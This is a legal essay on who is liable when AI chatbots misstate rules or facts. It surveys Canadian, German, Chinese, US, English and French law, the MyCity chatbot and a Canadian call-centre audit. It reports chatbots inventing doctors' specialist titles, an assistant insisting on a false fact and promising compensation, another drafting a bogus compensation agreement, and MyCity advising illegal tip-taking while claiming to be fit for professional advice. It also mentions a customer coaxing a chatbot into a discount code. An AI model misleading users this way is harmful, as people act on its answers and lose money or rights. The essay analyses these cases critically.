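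When a chatbot gives a rule that is stricter than the company's real one, holding the company to the chatbot's answer doesn't help the customer. Suppose a shop's chatbot gives the refund limit as 14 days when it is actually longer, and a customer throws out a leaking kettle on day 20, while a refund is still available. The customer can recover the missed refund only through a claim based on what would have happened without the misstatement, and has to prove that they would have asked for the refund.

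### Before and after the sale

The law that applies to the kettle largely depends on when the customer read the answer. If the customer read it before the purchase, the 60 days may be part of the contract. A court asks what a reasonable customer would have understood the shop to be offering, whatever the shop privately intended. The offer can also come from a machine. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English Court of Appeal treated an automatic ticket machine as making an offer for the car park's owner.

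The shop would probably reply that the customer clicked to accept terms that said 30 days. An older case, *Curtis v Chemical Cleaning* (1951), helps the customer. A woman took a wedding dress to a cleaner's and asked why she had to sign a receipt. The assistant told her that it excluded liability for damage to the beads and sequins, when it actually excluded liability for any damage. The dress came back stained, and the Court of Appeal would not let the company rely on the clause because its assistant had misdescribed it. This is about as close as the older law comes to a misstatement changing a rule, though the printed clause stayed the same for every other customer.

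English law also lets a buyer undo a contract they made because of a false statement. A customer who bought the kettle because of the 60-day answer could therefore return it and recover the price, which is nearly the same as getting the refund.

If the customer asked the assistant on day 20, the contract was already made. English law doesn't normally enforce a promise to improve someone's side of an existing bargain unless they give something in return. The relevant doctrine is then promissory estoppel, the form of estoppel that applies to promises about what someone will do. In *Hughes v Metropolitan Railway* (1877), a landlord gave a tenant six months to carry out repairs and then began talks about buying out the lease. The tenant put off the work while they talked. The talks failed, and the landlord tried to evict the tenant as soon as the original six months ran out. The House of Lords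 held that the six months had not run during the talks.

The kettle fits this pattern fairly well. The customer already has a contractual right to return it, and the estoppel only lifts the time limit. A customer whose contract gave no right of return would have more trouble, because English courts generally use promissory estoppel to stop someone enforcing a right, not to create a new claim. American courts go further. Under section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, they can enforce a promise that foreseeably led someone to act if injustice would otherwise follow, and they can limit the remedy to what justice requires. In either country, a quick correction weakens the claim. If the shop emails on day 22 to say that the limit is 30 days, the customer still has eight days to return the kettle.

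Apparent authority is technically difficult to apply to a chatbot because agency law assumes that an agent is a person. The official commentary to the American restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, and a malfunction has the same consequences as it would for any other instrument. The tribunal in *Moffatt* reached the same result by treating the chatbot's words as the airline's own. The idea of authority is still useful for setting limits. Customers reasonably expect a shop's chatbot to know the returns policy, as a clerk would, but they would not expect a clerk to give away most of the stock.

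The small UK business whose chatbot issued a code for 80 per cent off is a good test of those limits, although no court has ruled on it. The customer would first have to show that there was a contract. Under their terms, online shops often accept an order only when they confirm or dispatch it. If this owner had such a term and cancelled the order before then, the customer had no contract to enforce.

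If the shop had accepted the order, the owner could plead mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller quoted a price per pound for hare skins, although prices in the trade and in the earlier negotiations had been per piece. The court refused to enforce the bargain because the buyer must have known the quote was a mistake. Someone who spends an hour coaxing a chatbot into a discount would struggle to claim they thought it was an ordinary offer. Apparent authority fails for the same reason, because the customer's belief that the chatbot had authority must be reasonable.

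To claim estoppel, the customer would need to have suffered some harm from relying on the code, and the owner had returned the deposit. If the order was for £5,000, enforcing the code would have been worth £4,000 to the customer. Compensation for reliance would cover only wasted expenses, such as hiring a van to collect the goods.

A customer who got the same code by asking whether there were any offers would have a much better case. Shops do hold clearance sales at 80 per cent off, so the customer might have seen nothing wrong with the answer.

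### When a statute makes the answer a term

A consumer who can use section 50 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act avoids most of these arguments and needn't prove carelessness, because the section makes the trader's statement about the service a term of the contract. Section 57 stops the trader from excluding this liability in its terms and conditions, and the remedies include a price reduction. If a UK airline's chatbot gave a passenger the answer Moffatt received before they booked, the passenger could argue that the 90 days were part of the contract and ask for the difference in fare. No reported judgment seems to have applied section 50 to a chatbot yet.

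Similar rules cover what a seller says about the goods themselves. In the United States, section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code turns a seller's factual statement about goods into a warranty if it becomes part of the basis of the bargain. If the shop's assistant says the kettle switches itself off when it boils dry, the shop has probably guaranteed that it does. The statement "You have 60 days" is about the sale, not the kettle, so it fits these rules badly.

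Regulators can act without waiting for a customer to sue. The Competition and Markets Authority's guidance on AI agents is based on consumer law that the authority now enforces directly. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can fine a business up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and require the business to offer redress to affected customers. For people who relied on a wrong answer, redress could matter more than fines, because it could reach thousands of them without separate proof from each.

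### False specialists in Hamm

German courts have addressed the question through advertising law. On 12 May 2026, OLG Hamm, a higher regional court in western Germany, ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company (case 4 UKl 3/25). Its two managing directors work there as doctors and appear in public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick.

On 3 April 2025 the chatbot on the company's website answered three questions about two practitioners' qualifications. It called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, then in aesthetic treatments. Neither practitioner had completed any specialist training, and the last two titles don't exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

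The company said its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the website's texts and frequently asked questions, and both sides agreed that these contained nothing false about the directors. At some point the website had truthfully advertised other doctors at the company as specialists. The chatbot may have applied their titles to the directors, but the court did not try to find out.

A consumer association sued Aesthetify for misleading advertising. Aesthetify replied that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human decision lay behind its answers. The court held that the answers were the company's own commercial conduct. It relied on a 2021 decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated contracts assembled by an online document generator as the work of the company behind it, even though nobody there had decided on the individual contracts. California's AB 316 now rules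 out the kind of defence Aesthetify raised.

After the association's warning letter, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off, set it to answer neutrally whenever a question contained *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that removed the word from its answers. The court reasoned that because the company could fix the problem so easily afterwards, it had had enough control over the chatbot all along.

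That inference is a little quick. A filter on one word shows that a company can stop a mistake it knows about, not that it could have foreseen the mistake. The court's better argument was that people considering cosmetic procedures obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, so the company should have expected the question and tested the answer before launch. The court left open whether a company is also responsible for answers that a user provokes with leading questions, which would be the main issue if the case of the customer with the 80 per cent code came before a German court.

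The ruling orders Aesthetify to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to pay the association €260 for the warning letter. It doesn't require the company to honour what its chatbot said, and could hardly have done so for the claim that its directors were specialists. No patient was a party, and the association did not have to show that anyone had booked a treatment because of the chatbot's answers. DLA Piper reads the case together with *Moffatt* as an early sign that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. That seems right about responsibility, but the two cases have little in common on remedies.

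The court gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The judgment was not yet final in June 2026, according to *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a case note the law firm CMS published that July.

### A promise of 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court in eastern China reached the opposite result in a case about a general assistant. On 29 June 2025 a user asked the assistant about applying to a university, and it gave him wrong information about one of the university's campuses. When he corrected it, the assistant insisted that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan, about $14,400, if it was wrong, according to the legal newspaper 浙江法治报 (2026). After he pasted in details from the university's website, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did, seeking 9,999 yuan.

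The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. It hasn't published the full judgment, but lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons set out its reasoning in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026).

On intent, the court held that only people and organisations can make a legally binding declaration, so the assistant could not make one for itself. It also had not made one for the developer, because it was not the developer's agent, representative or messenger, and nothing showed that the developer had used it to convey a decision to pay compensation. By contrast, a shop that loads its returns policy into an assistant, or connects the assistant to its discount system, is using software to convey its own decisions. The Hangzhou reasoning might well bind that shop to a discount its software was set up to offer, though probably not to one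 the assistant invented.

The court found that a user could not reasonably rely on the promise as a commitment by the developer, because the output of such systems is so uncertain. The facts made this finding easy, since the user had told the assistant it was wrong before it offered the money, and suing seems to be the only thing he did because of the offer.

The court classified the assistant as a service. Chinese law holds makers of defective products strictly liable, but the user of a service has to prove that the provider was at fault and that the error caused harm, as Sixth Tone reported. The court found that the developer was not at fault because Chinese rules require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, not to get every answer right. The developer had also displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface. It had shown evidence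 of several layers of safeguards, which Air Canada failed to do. The court said it would expect more of a service in a field such as healthcare or psychological counselling.

### Whose rule was it?

The results most likely differed because the systems in Canada and Hamm were describing the operator's own business. An airline knows its refund policy, can test its chatbot against it, and invites customers to ask about it. The developer of a general assistant can't check what it will tell people about every university in China, and the Hangzhou court thought it was not technically feasible to review every answer.

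This explains the wrong information about the campus better than it explains the promise. The developer would have paid the 100,000 yuan, so in promising it the assistant was describing what its own operator would do. The promise did not bind the developer because the developer had not set up the assistant to settle claims, and because the user neither relied on the promise nor lost anything. If a developer put its own assistant on its billing page and the assistant told subscribers they could cancel within 60 days, the developer would be in much the same position as Air Canada.

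Sixth Tone reports that a man lost money when he cancelled a flight after Doubao, an assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, told him the cancellation fee was 5 per cent. The actual fee was 40 per cent of the ticket price. Doubao then promised him 600 yuan (roughly $90) and drew up a "compensation agreement", but he never received the money.

The airline had done nothing to suggest that Doubao spoke for it, so it could keep its 40 per cent. On the Hangzhou reasoning, the agreement wouldn't bind ByteDance either. The user could show a loss, but he would still have to prove ByteDance was at fault. The cancellation fee here and the bereavement fare in *Moffatt* are similar rules, and both passengers believed what they read. The legal difference is that Moffatt asked the airline's own chatbot.

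A Munich ruling shows that a company can also be liable for what its system says about somebody else. On 28 May 2026, a regional court decided that Google was responsible for its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results (LG München I, 2026). Schneier and Sanders appear to be describing this ruling, though they date it to June.

Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for a scam to searches for a Munich publishing house. When users ran that search, the overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and a link to dubious firms. The first source it cited, a law firm's article about a different company, did not mention the publisher.

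Google argued that it was only displaying other people's content. The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements, because they summarised the material in new words, arranged it under new headings and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. It added that the publisher would otherwise have had nobody to sue, because no website had made these claims. The court granted an interim injunction against most of them.

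The newer ruling from Aachen supports the same conclusion. Schebitz (2026), in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*, reported in October that the regional court there had issued an interim injunction over false claims in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, about a senior hospital doctor.

Both injunctions protected the person or company that the false statement was about. Someone who had cancelled a subscription because of the overview would have needed a different claim, based on their own reliance. If an overview included a false statement that the shop with the kettle never gives refunds, the Munich reasoning might help the shop get it removed, but that order would not compensate a customer who had believed the statement and thrown the kettle away.

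### Do disclaimers protect the company?

Neither Air Canada's link to the correct page nor Google's links to its sources protected the companies. The Munich court accepted that users might be able to check an overview against the linked pages, and might even know they should. But it held that a person who makes a false statement doesn't escape liability just because others could find out it is false. German courts already applied this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the headline.

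Aesthetify argued that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. The court in Hamm found no evidence of such general scepticism and thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, though the judges cited no studies for this empirical claim. They argued more convincingly that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot to talk to customers if it had expected them to distrust it. The Munich court similarly said that the overviews would lose much of their value if users had to check every link.

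In the Hangzhou case, by contrast, the developer won partly because of its warnings. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, concludes from the case that AI providers in China need clear warnings to avoid liability when users rely on their systems' answers. A general warning makes more sense on a general assistant, because the user can go to the airline or the university for an authoritative answer. A customer on the airline's own website has already gone to the source. By posting a notice there that "answers may be wrong", the company tells customers to distrust it about its own rules, without telling them which answers to doubt.

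Timing and wording also matter. In *Thornton*, the ticket referred to conditions posted inside the car park, which excluded liability for injury. The court held that this came too late, because the driver had already made the contract when the machine produced the ticket. A warning that a customer first sees in the order confirmation comes too late for the same reason. Under section 50, an assistant that answers "repairs take a week, but longer for kettles" has qualified its statement in time and has not promised to mend a kettle within a week. A standing line at the bottom of the chat window may not qualify anything, since it leaves the content of the answer unchanged. A court could instead treat it as an attempt to exclude liability, which section 57 would not allow.

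A disclaimer that defeats a customer's claim may not protect the company against a regulator or a consumer association. The association in Hamm only had to show that the answers were likely to mislead an average consumer into a decision such as booking a treatment, so it would not have mattered if one patient had read a warning and checked the doctors' profiles.

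## When is a government bound by its chatbot's mistake?

If Air Canada had been a US federal agency, Moffatt would almost certainly have lost. Since 1813, the US Supreme Court has refused to hold the federal government to its employees' mistakes the way courts hold private companies to theirs.

In March 1945, some farmers in Bonneville County, Idaho, applied to insure 460 acres of spring wheat with the government-owned Federal Crop Insurance Corporation. They told the corporation's agent, a local committee, that they were reseeding winter wheat land on 400 of those acres. The committee advised them that the whole crop was insurable, but the corporation's regulations excluded reseeded wheat. Those regulations had appeared the month before in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. A drought destroyed most of the crop in July, and the corporation refused to pay.

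In *Federal Crop Ins. Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the farmers by five votes to four. The majority accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed the committee, and it assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay. But Congress had provided that publishing a regulation in the Federal Register gives everyone legal notice of it, so this one bound the farmers even though they had never seen it. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, called that an absurdity and wrote that a farmer who read the Register closely enough to catch such rules "would never get time to plant any crops". The committee apparently didn't know about the exclusion either.

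In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a non-profit home-care provider in Pennsylvania asked Travelers, the insurance company that processed its Medicare claims for the government, whether it could claim for salaries that a federal job-training grant was already paying. A Travelers manager wrongly told it several times that it could, and the government demanded about $71,000 back. The Supreme Court held that the provider had to repay. The provider had lost only money it should never have received, and it should have known that Travelers could forward questions about Medicare policy but not settle them.

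The Court also faulted the provider for relying on spoken advice. Officials think harder about advice they write down, and other people can review it. A chatbot's answer is in writing, but it has neither of these advantages unless somebody at the agency approved the text beforehand.

Charles Richmond left his job as a Navy welder in 1981 because of poor eyesight. He drew a federal disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. Until 1982, pensioners lost the pension if they earned 80 per cent of the current pay for their old job two years running. Congress then changed the law so that one year was enough. When Richmond had the chance to work overtime in 1986, he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist told him the old two-year rule and gave him a copy of an official form that had stated it correctly in 1981. He asked again in January 1987 and got the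 same answer. Because he earned $19,936 in 1986, he lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993.

The board that heard his first appeal said he would presumably have learned of the change if he had asked the Office of Personnel Management, which ran the pensions, instead of the Navy. But that office had published the outdated form.

### Who controls public money?

Richmond lost too, seven to two, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion rests on the Appropriations Clause of the Constitution, which allows money to leave the Treasury only if a law provides for it. Congress had set aside money only for pensions that the statute grants, and the statute denied a pension to anyone with Richmond's earnings. A court therefore could not order the payment just because an official had misled him.

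Kennedy also worried that the executive could in effect rewrite a statute by misstating it. Suppose officials dislike a new limit that Congress has put on a benefit. They could advise everyone that the limit doesn't apply, and if courts held the government to this advice, it would have "the practical force of law".

A chatbot makes this danger greater, because an agency could change its advice to millions of people by editing one answer. But it weakens another of Kennedy's arguments, that nobody can expect perfect advice from hundreds of thousands of employees scattered across a continent. An agency that gives its advice through a single tool can test that tool's answers.

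Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in his dissent that fairness favored Richmond, who had asked the right questions and relied on an official publication. Somebody had to bear the cost of the government's error. Marshall pointed out that courts often read exceptions into strict statutes when an official has misled someone. In *Moser v. United States* (1951), a foreigner had claimed exemption from military service after the State Department wrongly assured him that he could still become a citizen. The Court let him apply for citizenship, although the statute had no exception for his situation. Marshall added that lower courts had been considering estoppel claims against the government for almost thirty years with no noticeable drain on public funds.

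Justice John Paul Stevens voted against Richmond but thought the Appropriations Clause had nothing to do with the case, because Congress had funded the pension programme as a whole and the dispute was about who qualified. Stevens seems right. An agency that pays a pension because it misread the statute has made a mistake about eligibility, and few people would say it has raided the Treasury.

Richmond's hardship was also milder than that of the farmers in *Merrill*. In 1986 he earned about $7,400 more from driving buses than his 1982–1985 average of $12,494 a year, and he lost less than $4,000 of pension. The farmers lost most of a crop and had no insurance on the reseeded part.

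Kennedy also made the practical argument that liability would lead agencies to give less advice, and that people who can't afford lawyers would suffer most. This is plausible, but he treats occasional wrong advice as something people must accept in order to get good advice. People who can't afford lawyers are also the least likely to notice when the advice is wrong.

The Supreme Court settled that estoppel cannot succeed against the government in claims for public money, but left open whether it ever could in other cases. The Office of Personnel Management has since relied on the ruling to reject an employee's claim for annual leave that was based on mistaken official advice.

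Congress can still protect people whom officials misinform, as it did after *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981). A Social Security official had wrongly told Ann Hansen that she didn't qualify for a benefit, so she didn't apply until much later. She lost in the Supreme Court because the law required a written application. In 1989 Congress provided that a person who fails to apply because of such misinformation counts as having applied on the day they were misinformed, or on the day they became eligible if that was later. This is one of the few American laws that help people when an official makes a rule sound stricter than it is. It covers misinformation from "any officer or employee" of the Social Security Administration, which on a plain reading doesn't include a chatbot.

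### When following official advice is a defence

The government has much less freedom when it wants to punish someone for doing what it said they could do. In the early 1950s an Ohio commission investigating communism told witnesses that they could refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate them. But an Ohio law gave witnesses immunity from prosecution, so they had no right to refuse, and the state prosecuted them for contempt. The state's highest court upheld their convictions, reasoning that everyone is presumed to know the law. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959) the US Supreme Court held that Ohio could not convict people for refusing to answer when the commission had told them they could, and compared doing so to entrapment.

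*Cox v. Louisiana* (1965) applied the same principle to a civil rights protest. In 1961 the police chief in Baton Rouge allowed about 2,000 students to demonstrate across the street from a courthouse. Louisiana then convicted their leader, the minister B. Elton Cox, of picketing "near" a courthouse. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the statute didn't define "near" and so left officials on the spot to interpret it, and the chief had in effect told the students that across the street was not "near".

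Courts keep this defence narrow. The accused usually has to show that an official responsible for the law told them the conduct was legal, and that they reasonably relied on that advice. An answer from an enforcement agency's own chatbot might qualify, particularly if the agency had approved the wording, but an answer from ChatGPT would not. Even a successful defence leaves the law unchanged, so once somebody has corrected the advice, another demonstration across the street is a crime if the statute covers it.

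Some statutes also protect people from civil claims. Under 29 U.S.C. 259, *Reliance in future on administrative rulings, etc*, an employer has a defence if it failed to pay the minimum wage or overtime because it relied in good faith on a written ruling or interpretation. For the main federal wage law, the ruling or interpretation must come from the head of the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division. The employer keeps the defence even if the agency later withdraws the interpretation or a court finds it invalid, according to PolicyRisk's plain-language summary, *Reliance in Future on Administrative Rulings, Etc*.

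The workers bear the cost. Suppose an official interpretation wrongly says that shift supervisors in restaurants have no right to overtime, and a restaurant that follows it would otherwise owe each supervisor $3,000. The restaurant keeps the money, and the supervisors will probably get nothing from the government either, because the law that allows people to sue it for its employees' wrongs excludes misrepresentation. For as long as the restaurant can rely on the interpretation, the supervisors in effect work under the mistaken rule. Few other American laws come as close to letting an agency rewrite a rule by misstating it.

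A chatbot's answer would be in writing, but the employer would have to persuade a court that it was the division head's own interpretation. The Labor Department could settle this for any tool it runs by stating in a published notice whether it stands behind the tool's answers.

Taxpayers get less protection from wrong advice. Under 26 U.S.C. 6404(f), the IRS must cancel a penalty that resulted from its own wrong written advice, but the tax itself remains due. The taxpayer must have asked a specific question in writing, given accurate information and reasonably relied on the reply. If someone underpays by $5,000 because of bad advice and the IRS adds its usual 20 per cent penalty, section 6404(f) can save them at most $1,000. The Interactive Tax Assistant, the IRS's question-and-answer tool, carries a notice that its answers are not "written advice", apparently to rule out even this relief.

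### Legitimate expectation in English law

English courts start from a more generous principle, that it can be an abuse of power for a public authority to go back on a clear assurance. The leading example is *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999). Pamela Coughlan, severely disabled by a road accident, agreed in 1993 to move with a few other patients to a new unit called Mardon House, which the health authority promised would be their home for life. Five years later the authority decided to close the unit to save money. The Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise because only a handful of people had received it, it mattered greatly to them, and keeping it would only cost money.

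In *Coughlan*, the health authority had the power to keep Mardon House open, and its promise did not misstate any law. English courts will not normally make an authority do something that Parliament has given it no power to do. So the case is little help to a tenant when a council's chatbot tells them they qualify for a benefit that the regulations deny them.

A second obstacle is that other people have an interest in the decision. Reprotech, a company that wanted to generate electricity at a waste plant in East Sussex, claimed that the county council was bound by a planning officer's opinion that the work needed no new permission. In *R (Reprotech) v East Sussex County Council* (2002) the House of Lords rejected the claim. Planning decisions affect neighbours and the wider public, who are entitled to a say before the council decides. Lord Hoffmann said that the private-law idea of estoppel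 had no place in such cases, and that public law had already absorbed what was useful from it.

Among English authorities, the tax office comes closest to being bound by its mistakes about the law, because it has some discretion in how it collects tax. In *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte MFK Underwriting Agents* (1989), investors said tax officials had assured them that the gains on certain index-linked bonds would be treated as capital, not income. They lost because none of the officials' answers was clear enough. Lord Justice Bingham said that a taxpayer who wants to rely on an informal ruling must set out all the facts, ask for a fully considered answer, and say what they intend to do with it. The answer must also contain no relevant qualification.

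Someone who types a question into a chatbot rarely does any of this, while a company with a tax adviser does it routinely. A standing notice that "answers may be inaccurate" could also count as a relevant qualification, so an English agency can probably protect itself with a disclaimer more easily than a shop can.

Even clear guidance may not bind a government if it gets the law wrong. In 2003 the tax office published guidance that let employees claim losses on some shares they had received through option schemes, but in 2009 it decided that the guidance was mistaken. When one employee, Hely-Hutchinson, tried to hold it to the 2003 guidance, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2017 that the tax office could apply the correct law unless this would be seriously unfair to him, and found that it would not be.

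### The French rule on published mistakes

France has written a different answer into its code on relations between the public and the administration. Under article L. 312-3, which dates from a 2018 law, anyone can invoke the state's published interpretation of a rule, "même erronée" (even if wrong). French tax law has long had a similar guarantee. A person who followed the tax office's published reading of a text does not have to pay more because that reading was mistaken.

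The article covers only circulars, instructions, notes and ministerial replies that interpret the law or describe a procedure. They must come from the central state or its local offices, and the state must have published them on a website that a decree names for this purpose. The person's situation must not affect anybody else, and the protection ends once the state changes the interpretation. Nobody can use the article to avoid rules that directly protect public health, the environment, or the safety of people and property.

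The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has read the article strictly. In 2022 it advised that undocumented migrants could not use the article to invoke a 2012 circular on when officials should grant residence permits. The court reasoned that the circular guided officials in using their discretion and did not interpret a rule.

If the Idaho farmers had read in such a circular that reseeded wheat was insurable, they would have had a good claim under a rule like this. Richmond's claim would be less certain, because his form correctly described the law of 1981, and French courts treat tax guidance as lapsed once the text it interprets has changed.

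A chatbot's answer would almost certainly not qualify. It isn't a circular or a ministerial reply, and the state has not published it if only one person has seen it. A user can invoke a mistaken circular from a designated website if the chatbot quotes it accurately, but has nothing to invoke if the chatbot misquotes a correct one. The article therefore favours people who read the circular over people who only ask about it. Ministries could change this by publishing their chatbots' approved answers on a designated site, since these would then look much more like ordinary guidance.

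### What US agencies tell people

American agencies give a growing share of their legal explanations through automated tools, but people who rely on these tools have little protection under the doctrines above. For *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025), Blank and Osofsky looked at every federal agency between 2019 and 2023. They did part of the research for the Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure. They compared the answers of the two most developed tools with the underlying law. In autumn 2021, they held ten interviews with officials from the immigration, tax and student aid agencies and from the agency that supports such projects across government.

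The interviews help explain why agencies practise what Blank and Osofsky call simplexity, presenting complex law as simple without changing it. One official told them that people "don't read" and want very short answers, and others agreed that automated tools had to be even simpler than printed guidance. But any exceptions an agency leaves out to shorten an answer still apply to the reader.

Blank and Osofsky give the example of a permanent resident of the United States who wants to spend eight months abroad looking after a sick relative. When they asked Emma, the immigration agency's virtual assistant, about such a trip, it replied that a trip of less than a year usually doesn't affect permanent resident status. This is correct, but an absence of more than six months can break the continuous residence required for citizenship, and the applicant then has to prove that it didn't. Emma offered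 a link to the citizenship requirements, but a user had to open it and then read a further page to find the warning. An immigration lawyer would probably have mentioned citizenship without being asked.

The tax tool can also be too strict. Blank and Osofsky imagine a student whose swimming scholarship requires her to compete and to help with fundraising. The tool asks how much of the scholarship is payment for services. If her parents answer "all", it tells them the scholarship is taxable. But it never asks whether the university would cancel the scholarship if she couldn't take part, for instance because of an injury. If the university would not, the scholarship is not taxable under a 1977 IRS ruling.

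These mistakes are rarely discovered. An auditor might have challenged the parents if they had wrongly left the scholarship off the tax return, but the IRS is unlikely to tell them that they paid too much. Wealthier families can pay an adviser who knows about the 1977 ruling, so Blank and Osofsky worry that automated guidance will widen the gap between people with access to the law itself and people who have only the government's summary.

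The officials interviewed were not very concerned. One said that the tool's content could never be inaccurate, because the agency had vetted all of it, and that at worst a user might get the right answer to a different question. Some officials thought that people didn't rely on the tools at all, even though the tax tool alone received more than five million visits in 2020. Those visitors probably did rely on its answers, since the IRS was recommending the tool to them and its staff answered only 11 per cent of the phone calls it received in 2021.

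None of the agencies published an archive of old answers or seemed to have plans for one, so a taxpayer audited two years later may be unable to show what the tool told them. The warnings were also limited. The tax tool had its notice about written advice, but it didn't tell users that its answers wouldn't bind the IRS or support a "reasonable basis" defence against a penalty. Aidan, the student aid agency's assistant, had no disclaimer about its advice.

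The study rests on only ten interviews, all with agencies that had built or supported such tools, and Blank and Osofsky did not interview users. Staff had written and approved the tools' answers in advance, so the errors in the study come from simplification. A tool that composes its own answers can add other errors, in text that nobody has vetted.

Blank and Osofsky recommend that agencies warn users when the law is unsettled or conflicts with an answer, date their answers, keep a public archive and let users download a record of the conversation. They also think users should be able to hold an agency to an answer if its tool gives everyone the same text. If the answer depends on what the user typed, the user should be able to use it only as a defence against penalties, because people could otherwise enter false facts to get a binding answer.

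Even the proposal to bind agencies would leave many people unprotected. It covers only statements that do not conflict with the law, so it would help where the law is unclear but not where the tool is wrong. If he lost in court, the car salesman who asked the tax tool about his MBA would avoid the penalty, but he would still owe the tax because the tool's answer depended on what he had entered.

The Administrative Conference of the United States adopted twenty recommendations in June 2022. In the summary of *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), the Conference accepts that people may rely too much on answers that seem personal. It agreed that users should be able to get a written record, but it was more cautious than Blank and Osofsky about penalties. It asked agencies to consider whether good-faith reliance should be a defence, and to tell users clearly what they decide.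 The Conference can only advise, so each agency can still decide against allowing that defence.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its online services. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service and, unlike Emma, wrote its own answers. The city advertised it as a source of "trusted information" from more than 2,000 official web pages.

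In March 2024 the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY reported the results of their tests of New York City's chatbot. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, the chatbot said that businesses could take a share of their workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in the city, except that landlords can turn away these tenants in rare cases. The chatbot also got the minimum wage wrong. When a tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if the landlord doesn't make repairs, it answered no, although they sometimes can.

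At launch, a note on the page warned that the chatbot might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". After the report, the city labeled the chatbot more prominently as a beta product and told visitors not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter then asked, the chatbot answered that it was suitable for professional business advice.

Earlier that month the city's commissioner for small businesses, Kevin Kim, had mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel and said, "That can't happen to government." He was talking about losing the public's trust, but his remark was also nearly right about liability, because New York's courts almost never apply estoppel against the city. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the city had mistakenly issued a permit for a 31-storey apartment building on a site where zoning allowed only 19 storeys. The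 state's highest court let the city revoke the permit after the developer had built most of the tower, and the developer later had to remove the top twelve floors.

A café owner who relied on the chatbot would have fared no better. If the owner kept $100 of the staff's tips every week for a year and the staff sued, the owner would have to pay back $5,200. New York law can also double the award, unless the employer had a good-faith reason to think the payments were lawful. A screenshot of the chatbot's answer might save the owner the second $5,200, but it would not entitle the owner to keep the tips. The federal defence for employers wouldn't apply, because the answer came from the city and not the Wage and Hour Division. A shop that refused cash would risk a fine of up to $1,000 for a first violation, and could at best ask the city for leniency.

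This assumes that somebody complained. If the café's staff had asked the same chatbot about their tips, it might have told them that the owner was right. If a landlord had turned away a tenant because of a voucher, the tenant would have had to know the law, find a lawyer or a city agency, and look for somewhere to live in the meantime. The written rules still protected these people, but unless they enforced their rights, the city's mistake would have harmed them.

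The French rule would not have helped them either, because MyCity belonged to a city and not to the state, its answers were not published guidance, and the disputes affected third parties. The limit on third-party disputes is sensible. If the city had been bound by its chatbot's answers about tips and vouchers, café owners and landlords would have gained at the expense of workers and tenants who had never used it. It would have been fairer for the city to waive its own fines for businesses that could show they had followed the chatbot's advice, while leaving workers' and tenants' claims intact.

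Mayor Eric Adams defended the chatbot and promised to fix it. The city improved some of the answers and seems to have limited the questions it would take. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Building the chatbot's foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. By 4 February the city had taken it down and was directing visitors to its main website. In *Richmond*, Kennedy had feared that agencies would cut back their advice if courts made them liable for it. New York withdrew its chatbot because of bad publicity and a budget gap, apparently without any court having held the city to any of the chatbot's answers.

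## How often do AI systems misstate rules, and do people act on what they say?

The reporters who tested New York City's chatbot were looking for bad answers, so the errors they found don't show how often it was wrong. An error rate requires a fixed set of questions and someone who knows the right answers. It also needs a human baseline, because people who don't ask a chatbot will often phone a call centre, whose staff also make mistakes.

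### Charlie and the call centre

Canada's tax agency offers one of the few direct comparisons. For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, an audit published by the Auditor General of Canada in October 2025, auditors phoned the agency 167 times between February and May with general tax questions. Staff answered only 17 per cent of the questions about individual taxes accurately, and the same share completely. The auditors also listened to a representative sample of real calls the agency had recorded. The table gives the share of accurate answers.

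| | Auditors' calls: general questions | Real calls: general questions | Real calls: the caller's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

The 17 per cent figure that made headlines describes only part of the service. Only about a fifth of the calls that staff answer are about general rules. In most of the others, the caller wants something like the status of an application, which the agent can look up. Still, callers use the general questions to find out what a rule requires, and real callers who asked general questions about individual taxes got an accurate answer only half the time.

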